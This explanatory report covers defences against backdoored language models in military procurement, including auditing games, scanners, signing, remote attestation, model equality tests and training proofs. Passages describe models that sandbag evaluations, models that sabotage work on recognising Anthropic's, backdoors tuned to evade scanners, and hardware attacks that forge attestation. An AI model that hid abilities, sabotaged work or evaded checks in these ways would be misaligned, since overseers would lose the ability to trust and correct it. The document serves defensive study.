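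The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most runs it had one other tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the weights.

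All three tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the suspect model. One tool forced the suspect model to begin its answer with chosen words, another had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and the third had it write the user's next message. When the agent had to use these techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat alone, so the variety of prompts seems to have mattered a great deal.

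Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped in some cases. Sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into features that people can label, raised detection of one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two of the query tools detected it in 15. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%, because the altered models produced false confessions.

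The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers comes closest to a backdoor, since it depends on who is asking. The agent rarely found it by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that used the weights helped. When the suspect model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. From these messages, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it. Microsoft's first step works for the same reason, since a model that writes the user's side of a conversation may reproduce the trigger from its training data.

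An ordinary customer's access may still not be enough. The successful tools needed control over the prompt format, which a chat window doesn't give. They also did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An expert may also get more from the weights than this agent did, because the agent sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

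A different game favoured access to the weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which hid their abilities during evaluations. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those models. A model that deliberately does badly may be hard to tell from one that lacks the ability, and the same difficulty arises when a summary leaves something out.

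An audit's result also depends on the people who run it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit of its new models on five models, using only the models' behaviour. Three sabotaged work when they recognised it as Anthropic's, and two were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with the models. A researcher who had two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly, while the agent's summaries and average scores identified only one saboteur.

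The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, and it disappeared when the agent averaged thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. But the saboteurs had no training in hiding their behaviour, and the auditors knew what Anthropic's work looks like, so they could set up the conditions that triggered the sabotage. A vendor's auditors would find it harder to imagine the conditions in which a military customer would use the model.

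### The vendor runs the buyer's scanner

A buyer may be able to get much of the benefit of access to the weights while they stay with the vendor. The simplest arrangement is for the buyer to send the vendor a scanner, which the vendor runs before returning the results. This costs little and may be enough if the buyer is worried only about tampering by outsiders.

A buyer that distrusts the vendor still has to assume that the vendor ran the scanner unchanged, ran it on the model it will deliver, and reported the real output. The buyer could send the vendor a few small models with known backdoors and check that the reported results flag them. This would expose a vendor that never ran the scanner, but not one that ran it on the small models and invented a result for the large one.

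A vendor that has the scanner can also tune a backdoor to evade it. The buyer can reduce this risk by sending a new scanner shortly before delivery and requiring results within hours, although a vendor that knows the published methods could prepare for most of them.

### Assessors inside the company

A buyer could also send people to the developer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a set scope of work. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

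Assessors inside the company can investigate an unexpected result, as the researcher did in Anthropic's auditing game. If their access extends to training records, they can also check whether someone had the opportunity to tamper with the data. A buyer still has to trust their skill and independence, and to ask what the agreed scope leaves out. For example, assessors who are allowed to read safety reports but not to run their own code on the weights can't carry out Microsoft's scan.

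A defence ministry would probably want its own assessors, cleared to know how its forces use the model. They could test place names, units and situations that the ministry wouldn't share with the vendor as possible triggers. The ministry should also insist on seeing the findings without the redactions made for the public version, since a redacted detail could be the trigger. OpenAI already provides the Pentagon with cleared engineers, and under this arrangement the ministry would send cleared staff to the vendor.

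Such assessors would still depend on the vendor's computers. A dishonest vendor could show them a clean copy of the model or alter the tools they use. It could also use a type of backdoor that cryptographers have proved undetectable even to someone with the weights, if anyone manages to build one for this kind of model.

### A sealed machine

In a sealed test, the vendor supplies the weights and the buyer supplies the scanner, but neither can see what the other supplied. NIST's system for the IARPA programme was similar. It ran the teams' detectors on models the teams couldn't see, inside a machine with no network connection, and only results and logs came out. NIST could see everything, so in a sealed test both sides would have to trust whoever ran it. A frontier vendor might be reluctant to send its weights to a government laboratory, even briefly.

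Processors that encrypt a program's memory while it runs could reduce the need for a trusted host. The vendor would load the weights and the buyer would load the scanner, both in encrypted form, after checking hardware attestation that the machine was running the agreed software. The vendor then couldn't study the scanner and tune a backdoor to evade it, and the buyer couldn't copy the weights.

The two sides would also have to limit what leaves the machine. Suppose the scanner may report ten candidate triggers of up to ten tokens each. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 210 bytes. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters occupy roughly 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so smuggling them out through the results would take more than 600 million scans. But 210 bytes could hold a password or a line of private training text. A vendor might therefore want to inspect the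 candidates before releasing them, though a dishonest vendor could then remove the real trigger. The two sides could instead agree to receive the same results at the same moment.

The buyer would still have to trust the maker of the processor and the software that enforces the rules. It would also need evidence that the model in the sealed machine is the one its forces will use. A sealed machine is better suited to a scan than to an investigation, because the program has to contain every test in advance. If the scan found something odd, the buyer would have to write another program and ask the vendor for another session.

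## Proving which model is running and how it was trained

A test result applies only to the model that the tester examined, and the vendor, an intruder or the cloud company that runs the servers could later put a different model behind the same interface. A buyer without the weights therefore needs evidence that its forces are using the model it tested. Evidence about how the vendor trained that model is separate and much harder to get.

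### Signing the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest even from the 140 gigabytes of weights in a model with 70 billion parameters. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two files with the same digest. A digest therefore identifies a model without revealing its weights.

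Vendors can use digests to sign a model as follows.

1. The vendor hashes every file in the model and lists the digests.
2. It signs the list with a private key that only it holds.
3. It publishes the signature with the model, and may also record the signing in a public log.
4. The recipient hashes the files again, compares the digests with the list, and checks the signature with the vendor's public key.

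The main open standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* on behalf of a working group that includes Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025. The accompanying software works with ordinary key pairs or with Sigstore, a signing service whose log anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. The software can sign or verify a model with one command, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

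The log helps against an insider who misuses the vendor's signing identity, because the vendor can check the log for signatures it didn't make. Google (2025) notes that it also stops a signer from quietly giving different models to different users. A model built for a single defence ministry would lose most of that protection, since no other customer has a copy to compare.

A buyer with only query access can't carry out the last step, because it has no files to hash. The vendor can send the buyer a digest and a valid signature, but neither shows which model the server is running.

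### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a processor hashes the software it loads and signs a report containing the hash, so that someone far away can check it. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine and from its operator. The sealed machine in the previous section would depend on the same technology.

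*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) considers a case close to the military buyer's, in which a secret language model runs behind a server program whose code is public. The buyer has to trust someone at almost every step.

1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret key and a certificate. The buyer must trust the maker to protect the keys and to certify only genuine chips.
2. The processor hashes the server program as it starts. The buyer must trust the processor and its firmware to do this correctly.
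3. The server program loads the weights, hashes them and adds the digest to the evidence. The buyer can read this program's code and calculate its digest independently, so it doesn't have to take the vendor's word for how the program behaves.
4. The buyer sends a random number, and the processor signs a report containing that number and the digests. The number stops anyone from replaying an old report. The buyer must trust that nobody has extracted the signing key.
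5. The buyer checks the signature and certificates, then compares the digests with the ones it expected.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own reports. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 study of NVIDIA's system, each GPU combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a signing key. A chain of five certificates links that key to NVIDIA. With the newer Blackwell GPUs, the buyer has to trust both Intel and NVIDIA. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the buyer checks the two companies' reports together, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only if both are valid.

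The expected digest of the weights usually comes from the vendor. Imamura objects that the buyer then learns only that "something with this digest is running", not whether it contains a backdoor. But if the buyer also ran its tests on an attested server, it can confirm that the deployed model is the one it tested by recording the digest during testing and requiring the same one in deployment. The buyer doesn't have to trust what the vendor says the digest stands for, because it has tested the model with that digest itself.

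Imamura also proposes attaching the results of tests that need the weights. An auditing program runs in a trusted execution environment, hashes the weights, examines them and signs a report containing the digest and the findings. If the buyer's scanner ran this way, its result would apply to any server that later reported the same digest. Imamura's prototype only checks Python code for security flaws, but _PAL*M_ (2026) describes a system for attesting to the properties of large generative models on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. A vendor could run many audits and show the buyer only the favorable ones, so Imamura proposes that the buyer specify the audit in advance.

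The digest should cover more than the weights. Changing the system prompt can switch a trait on or off, and OpenAI reserves the right to update the classifiers around its model. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) ties each answer to the model, the input and the system prompt. It saves a lot of time by hashing the weights only once, at startup, and reusing the digest for every later answer. But if someone then altered the weights in memory, an attack of the kind Geller described, the reports would still carry the old digest.

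### Broken hardware

Attestation is supposed to work even if the operator of the machine is hostile. Researchers have broken this promise several times in 2026.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 of parts that someone can install on a server's memory in minutes. It let them start their own virtual machine on an Intel processor and replace its digest with a legitimate machine's. A server running a backdoored program would then pass attestation as the approved one. Imamura cites another attack, TEE.fail, which extracts the signing keys with equipment costing under $1,000.

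XCA's *Mior* (2026) attacks AMD's technology through software alone. It lets whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines, forge valid reports. In a commercial cloud, that means the cloud company or anyone who has broken into its systems.

The connection to the server is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can let the buyer check a genuine server and then divert the connection to a different machine. Sardar tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this attack.

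A defence ministry can protect itself from some of these attacks better than most customers. If the servers are in a guarded government building, a vendor would have to get someone inside to install a device. But the vendor would have to send its weights to that building, where the ministry's staff could attack the hardware and copy the weights. Imamura recommends that a party with no reason to cheat either side, such as a cloud company, host the machine. A cloud company is a reasonable choice if the buyer is worried about the vendor, but a poor one if the buyer is worried about a rogue employee of the cloud company.

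### Proving each answer without trusting the hardware

Cryptography can replace trust in the hardware, but it takes a lot of computation. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here the statement would be that a particular set of secret weights produced a particular answer.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) requires the provider to publish a commitment, which works like a digest and fixes the weights, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words. For each answer, the provider also commits to a record of the computation, then proves randomly selected steps of it. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 0.5 and 105 checks, that is one in 2¹⁰⁵, which leaves a wide margin even if the provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts.

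Song designed this system to catch companies that save money by serving a cheaper model. It is much less useful against a saboteur, because at the default threshold a provider could replace just under half the words in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 across the three types of check and makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, changing "urgent" to "routine" in a 200-word report alters only 0.5% of the words, well below the threshold. The system would still catch a provider that sent the whole request to a different model, because nearly all of the computation would be wrong.

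Producing a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. That might be acceptable for occasional checks on important answers, but the Pentagon's models are much larger and its users send many prompts.

### Detecting a changed model through queries

If the vendor offers neither attestation nor proofs, the buyer can save some of the model's answers during testing and check later whether the model still answers the same way. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists substitutes the buyer might look for: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version of the same model, a model from a different family, or a fine-tuned variant.

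The best-known method comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. Because answers to the same prompt vary, the test compares two sets of answers instead of looking for exact matches. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the original model and does the same with the current one. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the share of positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two models is then

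D = A(old, old) + A(new, new) − 2A(old, new)

where each A is the average share for pairs of answers from the models in brackets. Suppose two answers from the old model agree at 20% of positions, and so do two from the new one, but an old and a new answer agree at only 16%. Then D is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.32, or 0.08. If the model hasn't changed, D should be close to zero. To find out whether 0.08 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart.

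With 250 answers from each model and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected compressed and watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a company's output. Someone typing prompts into GenAI.mil by hand could collect 250 answers in about half a day. But a buyer who ran the test every week would get two or three false alarms a year, and each run would have more than a one-in-five chance of missing a typical change.

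The test almost always detected when one model replaced another, except within the Llama family. It distinguished the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. It was also weak at detecting when a model's weights had been rounded from 32 bits to 16. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for a buyer who fears that someone will add a backdoor by fine-tuning the model after it has been tested.

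Gao and colleagues also tried the method on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in 2024, and 11 of them gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Token probabilities reveal smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single output token and tracks the average of the probabilities the interface reports for it. The method can detect one step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, so a buyer could run it every hour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) has the same goal for interfaces that return only text, and also uses only the first token of the answer.

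Other recent work concerns resellers that claim to offer a well-known model but serve a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. Its test caught all 155 substitutions the researchers tried on 16 services and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. A military buyer could use this kind of test to check a model it gets through a cloud company, provided the vendor also offers that model directly.

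All of these tests have trouble detecting a provider that replaces the model only some of the time. D is a squared distance, so if a fraction r of requests goes to another model, D is r² times its value for a complete swap. If one request in ten goes elsewhere, D falls to 1% of that value, and 250 answers are far too few to detect the substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for the few answers that would be very unusual for the claimed model, instead of averaging. Partial substitution produces such answers, while an honest provider's choice of settings, such as a default system prompt, tends to shift all the answers a little.

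That still assumes some of the test prompts reach the other model. A saboteur could divert only requests that name a certain military unit, and then a test built on Wikipedia prompts would never reach the substitute. The test would also miss the signature backdoor if someone added it to the model after delivery, because answers to prompts without a valid signature would stay the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the method of Gao and colleagues to resellers, warns that passing the test doesn't certify faithful service. Attestation would catch both kinds of tampering, as long as the hardware is sound and the saboteur hasn't altered the model before testing.

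### Re-running parts of the training

Knowing which model is running doesn't help if the backdoor was there from the start, so the buyer would also want evidence of how the model was trained. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a procedure called proof-of-training-data.

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the digests with a 32-bit number of its choice to produce a random seed.
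2. Public algorithms turn the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter of one document would change both completely.
3. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals.
4. Afterwards, it gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.
5. The verifier recalculates the seed, searches the checkpoints for anything odd, and repeats the training between some of them to see whether it arrives at nearly the same weights.

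The seed stops the developer from inventing an innocent-looking training history for a model it trained on other data. The developer can't choose documents that lead to the weights it already has, because changing any document reshuffles the training data for the whole run.

Repeating the training is expensive, so Choi and colleagues look for a cheaper sign that each stretch of training really happened. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a document d and weights W, they define

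M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. M should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on d. If a developer makes up checkpoints, or joins two different training runs together, the jumps are missing.

Checking 1% of the documents in this way takes about 1.3% of the original training compute. The main experiment trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in 18 segments, so repeating one segment would add nearly 6%. Choi and colleagues also ran the memorisation test on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, and the effect was clearer in the larger models.

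The procedure detects large lies much better than small ones. When the researchers secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one training segment, repeating that segment exposed the addition. But 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each total 420,000 tokens, or less than 0.09% of a GPT-2 segment. That is almost 60 times smaller than the smallest addition they tested. They acknowledge that their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors, whether these come from a small amount of hidden data or a slight edit to the weights. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which commercial models go through after pretraining.

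The verifier needs the weights and the data, so a buyer with only query access would have to send assessors to the vendor or rely on another party's assessors. Choi and colleagues suggest using a computer cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks.

*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a protocol for checking training as it happens. The developer trains the model on one batch of examples, then reports the batch and the new weights. An auditor repeats the step on only the last layer or last few layers and measures the distance between the two results. If the developer secretly used a poisoned batch, the distance is larger than hardware differences would explain.

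They tested the protocol by fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It usually exposed a hidden substitution when at least 10% of a batch was poisoned. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, checking only the last layer showed a clear difference only when 50% of the batch was poisoned, but checking a few more layers helped. Each check was up to three times as fast as the training step. At that rate, checking every step of a frontier model's training would still take about a third as much computing time as the training, though the auditor could check a random selection of steps. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the developer.

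This protocol is aimed at an insider who lies to a supervisor about the data. If the developer truthfully reports a poisoned batch, the auditor repeats the step with the same poison and gets the same weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer could in principle prove that it followed the declared training procedure without showing anyone the data or the weights, but the amount of computation required makes this difficult. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving that a model produced a single answer, because training takes far longer, uses random numbers, and consists of steps that each depend on the ones before.

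*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the performance of earlier systems. The largest model in the comparison for which a system proved actual training steps has 10.1 million parameters. That system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove each step. At that rate, proving a run of 18,000 steps, as in the GPT-2 experiment, would take 184 days, even though the model is less than a tenth the size of that GPT-2.

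Proving only the fine-tuning is more practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning with LoRA add-ons. Each step takes about 17 to 31 seconds to prove, depending on the size of the add-on, so proving 10,000 steps with the smaller add-on would take about two days. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in a fifth of a second. But the proof doesn't cover how the original model was trained, so that model may already have a backdoor.

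Liang and colleagues' own system lets a developer prove how well its model predicts test texts chosen by an auditor. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so it can't train on them to improve the result. The researchers estimate a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, by adding up measurements of the main operations. The system's name includes "proof of training", but it doesn't cover the training run. It provides a trustworthy test score, but a backdoor with a rare trigger can evade this test as easily as any other.

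| Method | What it checks | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | Whether the declared data produced the weights | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training compute, plus any repeated segments |
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Whether the declared batch produced each update | 1.5 billion | About a third of a training step at best |
| Kaizen | Each training step, with the data kept secret | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
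| zkLLMPoT | A test score, with the weights kept secret | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens |

### A signed model with a backdoor

Suppose an outsider puts poisoned documents on the web and an honest vendor unknowingly collects 250 of them, the number that was enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The vendor hashes its training data, including the poisoned documents, and trains a model that produces gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. Suppose also that the buyer asks for every method in this section, and that they all work perfectly at full scale.

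| Check | What it confirms |
|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | The declared data, with the 250 documents in it, produced these weights |
| Signature on the weights | The vendor released this file and nobody has changed it |
| Remote attestation | The server has loaded a file with the same digest |
| Proof of an answer | The committed weights wrote this answer, gibberish or not |
| Model Equality Testing | The model answers as it did when the buyer tested it |

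Every check passes and every statement in the table is true, but the phrase still triggers the payload. A verifier who repeated the relevant part of the training would only recreate the backdoor.

The check on the training data would fail if the vendor removed the documents from the record, so the vendor passes because it honestly declared data it didn't understand. A dishonest vendor could pass the same way by declaring its own poisoned documents, if nobody reads them closely enough.

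### What attestation rules out and what it leaves

Attestation is most useful against people who tamper with the model after the buyer has tested it. If a cloud company swaps in a cheaper model, or an intruder edits the stored weights, the digest changes. To avoid detection, the intruder would also have to forge the attestation report, or instead alter the weights in memory after the server has hashed them.

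A verified training record can also rule out an unrecorded training run, such as an insider fine-tuning the model on private examples just before release. After such a run, the final weights would no longer follow from the last recorded checkpoint. This currently works only for changes large enough to distinguish from the small differences that hardware causes between identical runs.

A training record that covers the data and code but not the random seed doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a vendor free to choose its own random numbers can hide one in some simple networks. The seed in proof-of-training-data removes nearly all of this freedom, because the vendor has only about four billion seeds to choose from.

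A false starting record is harder to deal with. Choi and colleagues note that a developer could fake a training run by presenting the finished model as the random starting point. Their seed prevents this when training starts from scratch. But many companies start from another company's model, and their records can prove only which file they started with. If the supplier planted a backdoor in that model, the records begin too late to show it. Similarly, a document's digest can verify its text but not its origin. If the vendor's records label a page as a news article when it came from an expired domain that an attacker had bought, hashing the page won't reveal the error.

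An accurate record is still useful once someone learns what to look for. If investigators identify the 250 documents a year later, a vendor with signed lists of its training data can check which of its models trained on them, and a buyer can find out whether it is using one of those models. The vendor would need to keep the text as well as the digests, because a copy of a document with one extra space has a completely different digest.

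## What vendors must disclose, and what disclosure can show

A vendor that keeps good records can find out whether a poisoned document reached one of its models, but this helps a buyer only if the vendor shares the answer. Cryptographic proofs of training don't yet work on models as large as those the Pentagon buys, so for now buyers depend mainly on the vendor's own documents to learn how a model was made.

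### The documents a buyer can ask for

A training-data summary describes where a model's data came from, usually by broad category, such as public web pages, licensed books or text generated by other models. It can expose a careless vendor, such as one that bought its fine-tuning examples from an unknown contractor. It is unlikely to expose an outsider who poisoned web pages, because those pages fall under "public web pages" along with billions of clean ones. A vendor that planted a backdoor would leave the examples it used out of the summary.

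An AI bill of materials is a list of a model's components, including the base model, the data sets and the software, often with a digest of each file. Two open formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and data sets. The list is most useful when the threat comes from a supplier further up the chain. If a contractor sells an army a coding assistant built on Qwen, the bill of materials should list Qwen, and the army can then test whether the assistant writes worse code for the army's own forces. A thorough list would also include any model that wrote training data, since a model can pass on a trait through text that looks harmless. But a company that renames a Chinese model to hide its origin can also leave it off the list. The buyer might still detect the omission with a test that identifies models from their answers.

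Access records show who could change the training data and the weights, and ideally who did and when. They are the best of these documents for finding a rogue employee. If someone altered the weights, the records might narrow the suspects from thousands of staff to the few accounts that wrote to that file. An intruder using a stolen password would appear under the employee's name, which would still give investigators a place to start. This works only if the people listed in the records can't edit them. The records wouldn't help against an outsider who poisoned a web page, because the vendor's crawler would have collected the page as usual.

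In an incident report, the vendor tells the buyer about a break-in, theft or fault it has found. The report could reveal an intruder or a careless insider, or an outsider's attack if the vendor spotted the poisoned data. It won't cover a backdoor that nobody has noticed, and a vendor won't report its own sabotage.

### Would a public summary reveal 250 poisoned documents?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for this summary, in which companies list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies can list fewer.

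The largest training set that Souly and colleagues used had 260 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents would make up about 420,000 of them. If the text came from 10 million domains, each would supply an average of 26,000 tokens. If an attacker served all 250 documents from one expired domain, that domain would hold 16 times the average. At most one domain in 16 can hold that much, so this one would be in the top 10% by size, and the vendor would have to publish its name.

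The attacker's domain would be one of a million names on the list. A buyer could compare the list with registration records to find domains that changed owners shortly before the vendor scraped them. If 1% had, the buyer would have 10,000 sites to check and would need copies of their pages from the time of the scraping. The attacker could also keep off the list by spreading the documents across 250 small domains, which would add only 1,680 tokens to each. If the attacker posted the text as comments on a large news site, the news site would appear in the summary but raise no suspicion.

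California's law on training-data transparency, in force since January 2026, is less specific. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their data sets, including the sources or owners, when they collected the data, and whether they used synthetic data. They must also give the number of data points, which can be a range. Adding 250 documents to a set of billions would not change any of these answers.

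Both laws also have military exemptions. The EU's act doesn't cover AI systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California exempts systems that are developed for those purposes and that only federal agencies can use. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for US national security users, would probably qualify for the California exemption. A buyer could still read the summary for a related commercial model, but that summary wouldn't cover any extra training the government version received.

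The UK's voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025, is closer to what an investigator would need. Developers who follow it record the address of each public page they collect and when they collected it, so they can check later whether a reported poisoning attack reached their data. But these records alone wouldn't reveal the 250 documents.

### What US law requires

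Congress has so far mostly told the Pentagon to write rules for AI security instead of writing them itself. Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity of its AI, covering threats such as model tampering and attacks through suppliers. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that the department buys, covering data poisoning, insider threats and tampering. The department is supposed to build this framework into its procurement rules. Section 1532 orders the department to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems.

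Section 1513 could make the documents described above a condition of contracts, but much depends on how the requirements are worded. A vendor could meet a requirement to "manage the risk of data poisoning" by writing a short description of its filters. A requirement to keep the address and date of every web page used in training would be much harder to meet with a written description alone.

In May 2025 the National Security Agency and its partners in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published guidance on securing the data used in AI, which the Pentagon could build on. It advises organisations to track where data came from, sign data sets and check digests, and it discusses attackers who buy expired domains. Vendors don't have to follow the guidance.

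Members of Congress proposed further measures for the fiscal 2027 act. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), by a Texas congressman, would have the Pentagon issue guidance to AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting unusual activity. It covers contractors of any size but explicitly makes all of the measures optional.

In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed an amendment to create an antitrust exemption for companies that share information about AI security risks. The text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), defines unauthorised access to AI to include backdoors, manipulated data and compromised training sets. Under the exemption, a vendor that found a poisoned domain could warn its competitors with less legal risk, at least where the attack served a hostile state or could lead to serious harm. The Senate ordered the amendment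 to "lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, the bill from Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would require more from vendors than any other proposal. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Pentagon, a threshold that the four contracts signed in July 2025 could meet. According to Vincent, these companies would have to say who has access to the weights and training, describe their security measures, and report past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted.

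The bill sets three time limits:

| What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Certify that its information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| Report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights | 72 hours after discovering it |
| Report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour | Seven days after discovering that it is material |

Both reporting deadlines start when the company discovers something, so a backdoor that nobody finds never has to be reported. A company could also spend two months deciding whether an odd result is material and still meet the seven-day limit, if it reported within a week of deciding.

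The 90-day limit leaves a smaller gap. An intern on a ten-week placement could get access to training code and leave between two certifications, unless the regulations also required interim updates. This is plausible, since the person accused of sabotaging a model at ByteDance was an intern.

The $100 million threshold would also leave out many of the companies that could plant a backdoor. A labelling company that supplies a vendor's human feedback may have no contract with the Pentagon. The regulations could cover such companies by requiring each large contractor to collect the same information from its suppliers.

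The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October 2026. If it passes, the defence secretary will have 180 days to write the regulations, so even if it is enacted in early December 2026, they might not appear until June 2027.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive mainly covers how the ministry's own teams should manage the risks of AI throughout a system's life, so what a vendor has to hand over depends largely on the contract. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, agreed in 2021, include traceability, but they are commitments by governments and don't list any documents a vendor must supply. A smaller ally that buys an American model will probably learn only what it can negotiate or what the US government passes on.

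### The Pentagon and Anthropic

These questions also arose in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, where neither side believed the other. Anthropic's contracts banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and in February 2026 the company refused to drop those bans. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

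The Pentagon's technical case changed as the litigation went on, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would do something like this. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that the threat was "model poisoning" through an update, and that Anthropic's access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern".

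Anthropic's reply came mostly from its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. He said that the company can't access, change or shut down a model after handing it over, and he pointed to the tests that the Pentagon and its cloud providers run beforehand. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't interfere with the model and Anthropic can't see the scores. The government offered no evidence against any of this, and relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own arguments.

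The claim about updates is much stronger than the one it replaced. The department and its cloud companies run the servers, so engineers can check whether Anthropic has a way into them, but they can't check in the same way whether the next version of Claude will contain a backdoor.

Anthropic's statement that it has no kill switch also leaves open whether Claude's weights contain a trigger, such as a phrase that makes it refuse every request. Inspecting the network could rule out a kill switch that lets the company stop the model remotely, but a trigger in the weights would need no connection to Anthropic. Anyone who could get the phrase into a document that Claude reads could use it. Nothing suggests that Claude has such a trigger, but evidence about who can reach the servers doesn't show that it has none.

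The table sets out how far a buyer could check each side's claims.

| Claim | By queries | By attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: Anthropic could alter a deployed model | Only after the change, if it is large enough to show | Would reveal changed weights, but network inspection is needed to find a way in |
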